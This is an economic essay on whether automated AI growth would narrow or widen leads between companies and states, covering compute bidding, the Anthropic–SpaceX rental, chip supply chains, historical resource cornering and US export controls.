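*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a chain of tasks with *weak links*, which limit output however well the other tasks go. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), the paper's preliminary figures show AI raising output by only 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might not be noticeable until after 2100. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth reaches only 13% a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner.

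The two sides disagree more about whether AI will ever do all the work than about factories. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. Binder starts his calculation after that point. He regards forecasts of slow growth as forecasts that full automation won't happen, and says they may be right.

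He also argues that growth wouldn't be held back much if a few tasks still needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At a doubling every 14 months, that leaves about five years to automate the last task. The argument is weaker if the remaining task takes a rare skill, because most of the freed workers couldn't do it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti are pessimistic about how fast it will spread, and input-output tables don't show whether they are right.

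An older objection applies even to full automation. Growth can stay at a constant rate only if doubling equipment doubles output, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) points out that the result changes if returns diminish even slightly. Limited land and good building sites are obvious reasons they might. But slightly diminishing returns take a long time to matter. If output rose with the 0.9th power of equipment, the growth rate would halve only after equipment had increased about a thousandfold. A leader with twice as much equipment as a laggard would grow about 7% more slowly, which would help the laggard a little.

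According to the same essay, growth of 30% a year probably couldn't last, partly because owners who spent all their income on more factories would run out of customers. A lack of customers might stop a company that needs to sell its output, but it wouldn't stop a state that wanted the factories for weapons, or any faction that valued industrial capacity for its own sake.

### What a head start is worth

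Suppose two factions begin automated growth from the same size, T years apart, and neither can grow faster than a rate g. When the follower begins, the leader can be at most e^(gT) times as large. If the leader had also started 1.5 times as large as the follower, the limit would be 1.5e^(gT).

| Growth ceiling | Three months' head start | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 a year | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
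| 0.95 a year | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 a year | 1.6 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Doubling every month | 8 | 4,096 | 17 million |

Early on, the head start gives a smaller advantage than this. While electricity supply takes four years to double, a one-year lead gives the leader only about 1.2 times as much electricity as its rival. During the next doubling, which takes two years, the ratio is about 1.4. It rises toward 1.8 or more only once industry has retooled.

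To get ten times as much capacity as its rival, a leader would need a head start of 3.9 years at a ceiling of 0.59, 2.4 years at 0.95, and a little over three months if output doubled monthly. AI developers today seem to be months apart rather than years. If they stay that close and the ceiling is near Binder's estimates for present methods, the levelling claim looks fairly good, because a six-month lead would give the leader at most 1.6 times its rival's capacity, compared with 64 times if output doubled monthly.

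The ceiling on growth can also rise, and the leader benefits first. If better methods raise it from 0.59 to 2 a year, and the laggard adopts them a year after the leader, the leader's ratio to the laggard grows from 1.8 to 7.4 during that year. The ratio then stays at 7.4 until the next improvement.

Forethought suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, which would make a ratio of 1.8 a large lead. That estimate seems too generous for the kind of growth Binder models, which mostly makes more copies of existing machines. Having twice as many of today's drones wouldn't give a faction the drones of 2056 unless it used the extra capacity to develop them.

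The formula fails if the factions have different ceilings. A leader growing at 0.95 against a rival's 0.59 multiplies its lead by 1.4 every year, and would gain a factor of ten in a little over six years. Shared delays soften this. In a one-industry model that Binder uses to explain delays, the growth rate satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

where a is the rate at which equipment would reproduce with no delay, and τ is the delay in years. Suppose the leader's equipment is twice as productive as the laggard's.

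| Delay for both factions | Laggard's growth rate | Leader's growth rate | Ratio multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.7 |
| Six months | 0.70 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Two years | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

The longer everybody has to wait for buildings, the less the leader gains from better machines, but its lead still grows.

Building times may differ by country. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. With those building times, Binder's model gives growth rates of about 0.7 and 0.6 a year before mining costs, so the faster builder would gain only about 10% a year on the slower one.

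Access to good sites could matter more if energy becomes the main limit. In the fourth part of Binder's series, the cheap solar system with batteries could double in 10 days beside the factories it supplies, and in 16 days at the end of a 1,000-kilometre line. If two factions started with equal power supplies, after 80 days the one with sunny land next to its factories would have eight times as much power as the one relying on the long line. The formula also fails if factions reinvest different shares of their output, for example if one saves everything and the other consumes half.

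Binder's model has no foreign trade, so its ceilings apply to a faction that owns every industry it needs. A faction that has to buy its chips or gears from outsiders can grow only as fast as they are willing and able to supply it.

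## When supply runs short, can the leader take it from its rivals?

A faction may buy scarce chips to use them or to keep them from its rivals. The rivals get fewer chips either way. But a faction that buys for use stops when the next chip would cost more than it earns, while one that buys to exclude rivals has to keep buying until nobody else can get enough to compete. A rough test of the motive is whether the purchase would still make sense if the rivals didn't exist.

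### Outbidding rivals

Suppose a leader's first accelerator earns $30 a day and each additional one earns 20 cents less than the one before, because the leader serves its best-paying customers first. A laggard's first accelerator earns $20 a day, and each additional one also earns 20 cents less than the one before. Both keep renting accelerators as long as the next one would cover its rent.

| Accelerators available | Leader rents | Laggard rents | Daily rent for each | Ratio |
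|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 125 | 75 | $5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 75 | 25 | $15 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | $20 | no rival left |

A shorter supply therefore widens the lead, contrary to the levelling claim. When accelerators are plentiful, both factions serve customers who pay little, and the leader's better software matters less. When they are scarce, the laggard's best customers have to outbid the leader's middling ones. The numbers are invented, but if supply is short enough, all the accelerators go to the faction whose best uses are worth the most. If new supply is split the same way for years, the factions' shares of the total stock move towards that split, as in the earlier model of a fixed yearly supply.

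A lagging faction can keep bidding against the leader with outside money. Investors or a government may pay for chips that lose money today because they expect the faction to catch up. How long they can do so depends more on financing than on chips.

### Anthropic rents a competitor's data centre

The biggest known case of one AI developer taking over another's compute is Anthropic's rental of xAI's Colossus 1, which began in May 2026. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers were running into usage limits. Colossus 1, in Memphis, by then belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had bought xAI. It offered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, according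 to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

Anthropic paid a lot to get computing power quickly. Its contract, which includes part of the newer Colossus 2, runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A year at that rate costs almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium.

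By September, the deal had grown to a maximum of $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported by Reuters and relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), in Chinese. In November, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic was spending around $3.1 billion a month and Google about $800 million.

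SpaceX's chip rentals began to displace its own use of the chips. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, overtaking revenue from Starlink, the company's satellite internet business. Musk pressed his engineers to focus more on revenue per chip than on technical benchmarks. According to Kitson, the company disbanded the team behind its image generator, and Musk briefly renamed an internal chat group to say that SpaceX was selling compute because its own products couldn't compete.

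This looks like the table above, with chips moving to the faction that earns more from them. But Colossus 1 was worth unusually little to its owner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that SpaceX had struggled to link the site to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also held several generations of Nvidia chips. When many machines train one model, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones, so adding Colossus 1 could have slowed the newer sites. Anthropic said it would use the capacity to serve subscribers, which is probably easier with a mixture of chips. So Anthropic may have outbid SpaceX mainly for hardware that SpaceX couldn't use well. The later expansion is better evidence of outbidding, since most of the chips at the newer site are from one recent generation.

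The rental also doesn't give Anthropic secure control. Either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), but only after initial lock-in periods that end in January and March 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). Musk has said that he might need to take the compute back if it becomes extremely scarce, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), also in Chinese. The leader could therefore lose this supply when the shortage is worst.

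The rent also helps pay for more hardware. SpaceX plans to invest $74 billion in new facilities in Texas and Arizona, equal to about 19 months of rent from Anthropic and Google at their combined $3.9 billion a month, before running costs. If Musk later decides to compete again, he will have more compute than he could have bought by selling his own AI products. The rental therefore widens the lead in compute that developers are using now, but narrows the lead in compute they could use at a few months' notice.

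Anthropic also buys compute from competitors other than SpaceX. Google, whose DeepMind laboratory competes with it directly, and the chip designer Broadcom have agreed to supply five gigawatts from 2027. Amazon has agreed to supply up to five more. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. These purchases easily meet the test of buying for use, because Anthropic had paying customers it couldn't serve. The sellers evidently preferred the money to keeping a rival weaker. A faction that cared mainly about its relative position might refuse to sell at any price, as governments do when they impose export controls.

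### Why chipmakers keep several customers

A supplier can lose money if one buyer takes everything. In the example with 100 accelerators, the rent is $15 because the laggard is bidding too. If the laggard gave up, the leader would rent all 100 only if the rent fell to about $10, and as the sole customer it could probably bargain for less. The supplier's income would fall by at least a third, so it has a reason to keep the laggard in business. The supplier would also lose more if the leader's product failed, because it would have no other customer.

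AI chips use nearly all of the world's advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS advanced packaging and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic chips. A company that wanted to cut off supply to rival chip designers would therefore need to control far less of the industry if it targeted packaging or memory instead of wafers.

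Morgan Stanley has forecast how much CoWoS packaging each big customer will want, in figures that 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reports in Chinese.

| Customer | 2026 (thousands of wafers) | 2027 (thousands of wafers) | Share in 2026 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 1,200 | 56% | 45% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 | 22% | 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 530 | 9% | 20% |
| Amazon | 88 | 126 | 6% | 5% |
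| MediaTek | 40 | 180 | 3% | 7% |

Nvidia remains by far the largest customer, but it accounts for only about a third of the growth between the two years. It sells to almost all AI developers and isn't a faction in the sense that OpenAI or Google is, so a large share for Nvidia doesn't by itself favour any one developer. Broadcom and MediaTek matter more here because part of their packaging goes into Google's own chips.

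The table covers every company that does this kind of packaging, and much of AMD's growth comes from outside TSMC. AMD is expected to send 270,000 wafers to other packaging firms in 2027 for its new server processors, up from 50,000 in 2026. That leaves about 260,000 wafers for TSMC, still more than triple the 80,000 in 2026. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) likewise reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share at TSMC to rise and Nvidia's to fall.

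The forecast is only weak evidence that TSMC balances its customers on purpose, because Morgan Stanley attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents, which AMD sells. TSMC's pricing is stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible increase that is modest for something so scarce, when memory makers have more than quadrupled their prices. A supplier that charges less than buyers would pay has to choose among them some other way. 华尔街见闻 describes chip companies negotiating with TSMC more than a year ahead, with unwritten rules about who comes first. Under such a system a leader can't simply outbid everyone, though an old customer with large orders probably gets better treatment than a new one.

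When the leading chip designers gain share, they mostly take it from buyers outside AI. The bank UBS expects Nvidia's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity to rise from 10% in 2026 to 30% in 2027 and Broadcom's from 10% to 16%, while Apple's falls from 38% to 14%. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip unit was also gaining 3-nanometre capacity in September. UBS expects AI to account for 72% of demand for 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, which would leave less to take from phone makers.

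### When it pays to buy supplies just to keep them from a rival

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out that a dominant firm can gain from hurting its rivals without driving them out of business. A firm that sells below cost to bankrupt a competitor loses money at once and profits only if the competitor leaves. If the firm instead makes the competitor's supplies more expensive, the competitor has to raise its prices or sell less, and the firm can raise its own prices straight away.

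The dominant firm usually pays more for supplies too, so the tactic works only if the price of its product rises by more than its costs. Suppose the leader gets two units of AI output from each chip and the laggard gets one, and the leader's buying drives the price of a chip from $10 to $16. The laggard's cost per unit rises by $6, while the leader's rises by $3. If the laggard has to pass on the whole increase, the leader can also charge $6 more and make an extra $3 on every unit it sells. A leader with fixed-price contracts for its own chips would gain even more. But if a third company has plenty of chips and keeps its prices down, the leader raises its own costs without being able to charge more.

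*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, 1982) examines how much a monopolist would pay for a patent that would let a newcomer enter its market. The reasoning also applies to a scarce machine or a block of factory capacity. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 and sharing the market is worth 40 to each firm. The newcomer will pay up to 40 for the patent, but the monopolist will pay up to 60, because losing the patent would reduce the value of its business from 100 to 40. The monopolist therefore outbids the newcomer, and it may leave the patent unused.

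This result holds only if competition reduces the firms' combined profit. If the two firms served different customers and sharing the market were worth 55 to each, the newcomer would pay up to 55 and the monopolist only 45. If sharing were worth only 10 to each, the monopolist would pay up to 90 and the newcomer only 10. AI factions therefore have much more reason to pre-empt their rivals if they expect the winner to take everything than if they expect several companies to prosper.

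One purchase is rarely enough, however, because chipmakers keep making chips. Kala Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, studied an incumbent and would-be entrants bidding for capacity sold one unit at a time, and showed that the monopoly may not survive. The earlier numbers show why. Suppose there will be two sales, and the newcomer can enter by winning either. If the monopolist wins the first, it will win the second for 40 and end up with 100 − 40 = 60. If the newcomer wins the first, the monopolist will end up with 40. Winning the first sale is therefore worth only 20 to the monopolist, while the newcomer, which expects to lose the second, will pay up to 40, so the newcomer wins the first sale and enters.

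A leader in AI may have an easier task than this example suggests, because one unit of capacity doesn't make anyone a serious competitor. If a rival needs a million accelerators to train a leading model, the leader can let it have half a million. The leader can also earn something from every chip it buys, unlike an unused patent. In the example with 100 accelerators, it would have to bid the rent up to $20 to shut out the laggard. Renting all 100 at that price would take 25 accelerators away from the laggard, but it would cut the leader's profit from about $570 a day to almost nothing. That could still be worthwhile for a faction that values winning the race more than profit.

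Higher prices also pay for new factories. If suppliers expand by 30% a year, as ASML plans to in 2027, a leader trying to buy everything must buy nearly three times as much in the fifth year as in the first. UBS expects the industry's CoWoS packaging capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a year later. If capacity rises steadily, packagers could handle about 2.5 million wafers in 2027, roughly what UBS expects customers to want. Another estimate in 华尔街见闻 still puts supply 700,000 wafers short of demand, so it is far from certain that the shortage will ease by then.

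Rivals can look for substitutes too. Packaging firms other than TSMC plan to reach 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Intel has a competing method that joins chips with small silicon bridges and reportedly costs 30–50% less per chip. Intel has also won an order for Google's next generation of AI chips. If the leader bought up all of TSMC's packaging, its rivals would take their business to Intel.

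Competition law stops some kinds of exclusion more readily than others. In 1912, a court decree cancelled contract terms in which power companies had promised the American aluminium company Alcoa not to supply any other aluminium maker. Overpaying for supplies to shut out rivals is harder to challenge. In 2007, the US Supreme Court decided a case about a timber company accused of bidding up the price of logs to ruin a sawmill. The court ruled that the accuser has to show that the buyer paid so much that it lost money on what it made, and that the buyer was likely to recover the loss later. An AI company that can use all the chips it buys would probably survive such a challenge. A government that wants its national champion to win can also choose not to enforce the law.

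### OpenAI's letters and the memory contracts of 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. That is up to 40% of world production, which DIGITIMES's *OpenAI's massive memory deal with Samsung and SK Hynix* puts at about 2.25 million wafers a month. Samsung could make 600,000–650,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix about 500,000, so to supply the full amount, the two companies would have had to turn away most of their other customers or build many new fabs.

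A purchase on this scale would have deprived rivals of memory, whatever OpenAI's motive. But a letter of intent generally doesn't oblige anyone to buy or deliver, and analysts in Seoul considered the volume unrealistic in the near term. One industry source told the Korean press that the volume reflected OpenAI's outlook for the next five to ten years. The letters also had an ordinary commercial purpose. Developers normally get memory as part of the accelerators they buy from Nvidia or AMD, but OpenAI was developing its own chips with Broadcom and would need memory for them.

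Public sources don't make clear how much of the 900,000 wafers became a firm order. OpenAI is very unlikely to have taken close to that amount so far, because it was using 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers also need DRAM. The number was an upper limit for a building programme that runs for years, and is best read as an attempt to get priority for future supply.

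In 2026, memory makers signed long-term contracts with many buyers. By the end of July, Samsung had signed five-year agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing with five more (Wang, 2026, *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*). By August, manufacturers had reportedly settled much of the following year's allocation (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). By October, long-term deals covered up to 70% of capacity, with AI companies and cloud providers signing for three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*).

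Ten large customers with five-year contracts will find it hard to take memory from one another, so these deals should help keep the present leaders close together. They are much worse for a late entrant. If 70% of the memory is promised in advance and production falls 10% short, buyers of the other 30% may bear the whole shortfall and lose a third of their supply. The large customers can cause this without intending to, because each buys for its own use but together they leave little for anyone else.

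Contracts also limit what a leader can do with a sudden advantage. Suppose better software lets one developer earn three times as much per chip as its rivals. It can outbid everyone for the uncontracted 30%, but to get the rest it has to wait for contracts to expire or persuade the holders to resell. SpaceX's rentals show that some holders would agree to this.

### The attempt to control the world's uranium

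Governments have tried much harder than any company to corner vital materials. On 13 June 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, wanted to control as much of the world's supply as possible. Jonathan Helmreich's *Gathering Rare Ores* (1986) describes the diplomacy.

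The richest known deposit was at Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo. American and British negotiators arranged to reopen the mine and buy 1,720 tons of ore at $1.45 a pound, or about $5 million in total. There were few other serious buyers, partly because hardly anyone knew what the ore was for. In December 1945, Groves reported that the Trust controlled 97% of the world's uranium output and 65% of its thorium. He expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years to build a bomb.

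Soviet teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in defeated Germany in 1945. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports that the head of the Soviet project later said this had saved about a year. The Soviet Union then opened mines at home and in the parts of Europe it controlled, and by 1950 East Germany was supplying over half of its uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the war ended.

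The 97% figure covered only mines that were already producing. Uranium is fairly common in poorer ores, and a government that badly wanted it would mine them whatever the cost. The Soviet project also needed little uranium at first. Its first reactor used only about 50 tonnes, so a rival shut out of nearly the whole market could start with what was left.

The Trust did well at buying uranium for its members' own use, and Congo ore was the main source of American uranium in the late 1940s. But factions that gain control of a scarce supply together still have to agree on how to share it, and the Trust's partners quarreled over the ore. They first divided it equally after the war, then in January 1948 Britain agreed to let the United States have the whole Congo output for two years.

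Compute is harder to replace than uranium was. A country can't discover new EUV machines the way it could discover new uranium deposits, and a leading model now takes hundreds of thousands of accelerators or more, so leftover chips wouldn't get a rival as far as leftover uranium did. But a determined state can accept costs that no company would, and estimates of how long it will take to catch up are likely to be too high if they count only today's suppliers.

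### Buying tungsten to keep it from Germany

German industry in the Second World War needed tungsten for cutting tools and armour-piercing shells. Germany imported tungsten ore from China across Siberia until it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, which left Portugal and Spain as its main sources. Britain and the United States had other suppliers and bought Portuguese and Spanish ore largely to keep it from Germany, so most of these purchases don't count as buying for use.

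The bidding drove prices up quickly. A ton of Portuguese ore cost about $1,100 in August 1940 and at least $6,000 by October 1941. In Spain the price reached roughly $16,000 in 1943, perhaps ten times what the ore cost elsewhere (Leonard Caruana and Hugh Rockoff, *A Wolfram in Sheep's Clothing*, 2003). People dug ore out of hillsides by hand, and output rose several times over. The Allies were buying ore to keep it from Germany, but their spending also brought more of it onto the market.

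The highest bidder did not always get the tungsten ore, either. Portugal's ruler, António Salazar, wanted to stay neutral and keep trading with both sides. In January 1942 his government agreed to let Germany have up to 2,800 tons over the following year in return for goods such as steel and coal. The Allies bought most of the ore mined in Spain in 1943, but Germany still got around a thousand tons. High prices did hurt Germany, which ran short of Spanish currency that year until Spain repaid it for debts from the Spanish Civil War.

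Threats achieved more than purchases. At the end of January 1944, the United States stopped oil shipments to Spain, which had hardly any other source. On 2 May, Spain agreed to limit its tungsten ore exports to Germany to 20 tons in May, 20 in June and 40 a month after that, a total of 280 tons for the rest of the year. Portugal banned all exports of the ore in June. Germany was plainly losing the war by then, which must have made both governments readier to give in, so the oil embargo was probably not the only cause.

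The Allies had some advantages that an AI leader would lack. Their enemy was short of foreign money, and they needed to hold out only until the war ended. Even so, buying up tungsten mostly raised its price for Germany. The Allies finally cut the supply by using their control over oil, which the sellers couldn't do without. An AI company has no obvious equivalent, but a government does if it can stop deliveries of lithography machines to a chipmaker.

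## Does needing other people's factories stop a leader from breaking away?

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them but rely on foreign factories and toolmakers. A leader that wants to outgrow everyone else has to keep these companies willing to supply it, or do without them until it has built replacements.

### Who controls which step

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a bloc they call the G7+, made up of the G7 countries, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The table uses their figures, except for the lithography date, which Epoch AI estimated.

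| Step | Who controls it | How far the other side has got |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | The Netherlands, for the most advanced machines | China probably won't have its own advanced machines until after 2030 |
| Other chipmaking machines | Mainly the United States and Japan | Foreign firms still have about three quarters of the Chinese market |
| Advanced logic chips | Mainly Taiwan | TSMC's capacity for its densest chips is over 11 times China's capacity for a less advanced kind |
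| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | South Korea (85%), United States (15%) | China's CXMT aimed to start mass production of an older type in 2026 |
| Refining of critical minerals | China leads in 19 out of 20 | A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years |

China depends on the G7+ for chipmaking machines, but the makers of those machines also depend on China. The machines contain strong magnets, nearly all such magnets contain dysprosium or terbium, and China refines nearly all of both.

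Goujon and colleagues think only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency. The United States relies on its partners even where it looks strongest.

### Why a leader might need half the world economy

The first objection Davidson raises to his own argument in the essay for Forethought is that countries that trade freely grow as a bloc.

Suppose a leader has 40% of world output and three rivals have 20% each. If the rivals don't trade with one another, the leader grows twice as fast as any of them. If they trade as one bloc with 60%, the bloc grows one and a half times as fast as the leader. A leader therefore needs more than 50% to be sure of outgrowing the rest, but less could be enough if its rivals didn't all trade as one bloc.

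Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output from about 25% to more than half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Since a 25% share can't rise eightfold, the 70% figure works only if the increase applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from one third to eight thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

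A bloc's share of world output is a rough measure of whether it can do without other people's factories, since output includes services like haircuts and restaurant meals. A bloc could have 55% of world output and still lack a machine it needs to make chips.

### What a break in trade would cost

Davidson's second objection to his own argument is that no country is self-sufficient. In his example, the United States produces more than half of world output and stops trading, which cuts output everywhere by two-thirds. If the leader had produced 60 units and the rest of the world 40, the leader would now produce 20 and the rest about 13. The leader would still have 60% of the total, so it would still be on course to outgrow the rest.

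Davidson suggests that a leader might accept this loss because growth would soon make up for it. The recovery time depends on the economy's growth rate before the break, g, and on whether the break lowers that rate. In the hyperbolic model, an economy a third of the size grows at a third of the rate, so getting back to the old level takes 2/g years. If the growth rate stays at g, recovery takes ln(3)/g years.

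| Growth before the break | Recovery if the growth rate is unchanged | Recovery if growth slows with size |
|---|---|---|
| 15% a year | 7 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every 14 months | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Doubling every week | 11 days | 20 days |

Davidson's remark that a few weeks of slower growth might be a small sacrifice applies only to the bottom row. In the middle row, which uses Binder's estimate for automated industry with present methods, the leader's population or armed forces would have to put up with years of lower output.

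The assumption of equal losses matters even more. If the leader's output fell by a factor of three, from 60 units to 20, while the rest's fell by a factor of two, from 40 to 20, the leader would lose its advantage. In general, a leader with a share s of world output stays ahead only if the factor by which its output falls is less than s/(1 − s) times the factor for the rest. This limit is 1.5 times for a leader with 60% of world output and 2.3 times for one with 70%.

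A country that breaks with everybody would probably lose more than the rest of the world would. The United States would keep its chip designers and some of its toolmakers, but it would lose Dutch lithography, most of its advanced chip production and most of its high-bandwidth memory. The rest of the world would keep all of these but lose American designs and tools, which would also be hard to replace. A leader with very good AI might quickly work out how ASML's machines function, but it would still have to build them and then build fabs around them. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be in a much better position, because it would mainly lack minerals.

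A leader that could survive breaking away may not have to do it abruptly. Davidson points out that it could instead demand a trade deal that lets it outgrow the others, or decouple gradually so that its output never falls. But a supplier like ASML can hold out for a large part of the gains as long as a rival faction a few months behind also wants to buy its machines.

A break in trade also stops only new chip deliveries. If a leader lost a fifth of its chips every year and got no new ones, it would still have about half after three years. Three years could be long enough if software alone can produce a decisive lead.

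### How power depends on what AI has to improve

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves its own software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots make more chips. Forethought expects them to start in that order, each adding to the ones before it. The table's percentages are Forethought's very rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside obstacles like regulation and war.

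| What AI improves | Main delay | Who controls progress | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, probably in the United States | 50% |
| Software and chip design | Many months to change production and make a stock of new chips | The same owners, with indirect influence for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | 75% |
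| Software, chip design and chip production | Years to build new fabs | Also the owners of mines, power plants and construction firms, including in China and the Gulf states | 90% |

Forethought concludes that power could become very concentrated, perhaps in a single company, if better software is enough to drive AI progress. If progress also needs better chips, companies in the chip supply chain would have some influence too, and if it needs many more chips, so would countries that can build quickly.

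The leader benefits from the order in which the loops start, because it can get ahead in software before it needs anything new from its suppliers. In one Forethought scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. The leader would then have much better AI but would still have to wait for other people's fabs. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips much faster, so suppliers would have far less time to use their bargaining power. As discussed earlier, the evidence doesn't yet show how far the software loop would go.

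Needing more suppliers doesn't necessarily spread power evenly. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so the Dutch government, or a government that can pressure it, could stop a leader or help it by deciding which factions get the machines.

China's position looks stronger the more the contest depends on physical industry. Two Forethought researchers have discussed whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win industrial dominance. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Huawei's systems need about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so this would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That would still be enough to match total American compute if China could make the chips.

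A single company would find it harder to do without other people's factories. Davidson imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI that buys $1 trillion of equipment and buildings, when the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, it would have to double its holdings every month. If they doubled every 14 months, it would need about ten years. Davidson originally bet against monthly doubling straight after AGI, but later decided it was more plausible after a large burst of software progress.

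### Chip controls since 2022

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 and expanded the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The policy resembles Davidson's gradual decoupling by a majority bloc because it depends on the cooperation of allies that make the machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the aim as strangling China's supply of compute while the United States and its partners widen their lead.

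China still makes far less AI compute. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

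Even this output relies partly on foreign factories. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained logic from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 750,000 use slower memory that China can make in quantity, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

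China has a larger share of the world's compute than it produces, because Chinese firms have also bought, rented and smuggled foreign chips. Goujon and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in April 2025 the United States had 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, or five times as much. American AI firms spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. If a dollar bought about the same amount of compute in both countries, continuing to spend ten times as much would move the American lead in compute from five times towards ten.

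Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

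Strict controls could therefore widen the lead greatly, or leave it at 5, roughly where it was in 2025. How likely each column is also depends on the policy. Strict controls give China a stronger reason to build its own industry quickly, but they also make that harder by keeping machines out.

China shows some signs of such a response. Sales by its five biggest toolmakers grew 36% a year over the seven quarters after mid-2024, while the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China shrank 3% a year. CXMT's share of the world's ordinary memory capacity rose from 10% in 2024 to over 16%. China has made slower progress in HBM and lithography, the steps that most limit its AI chips.

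A lead in compute also hasn't produced an equally large lead in AI. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by 3 to 14 months. Chinese developers have made up for some of their compute shortage by using more efficient algorithms and training on the outputs of American models.

### What the controls cost the United States

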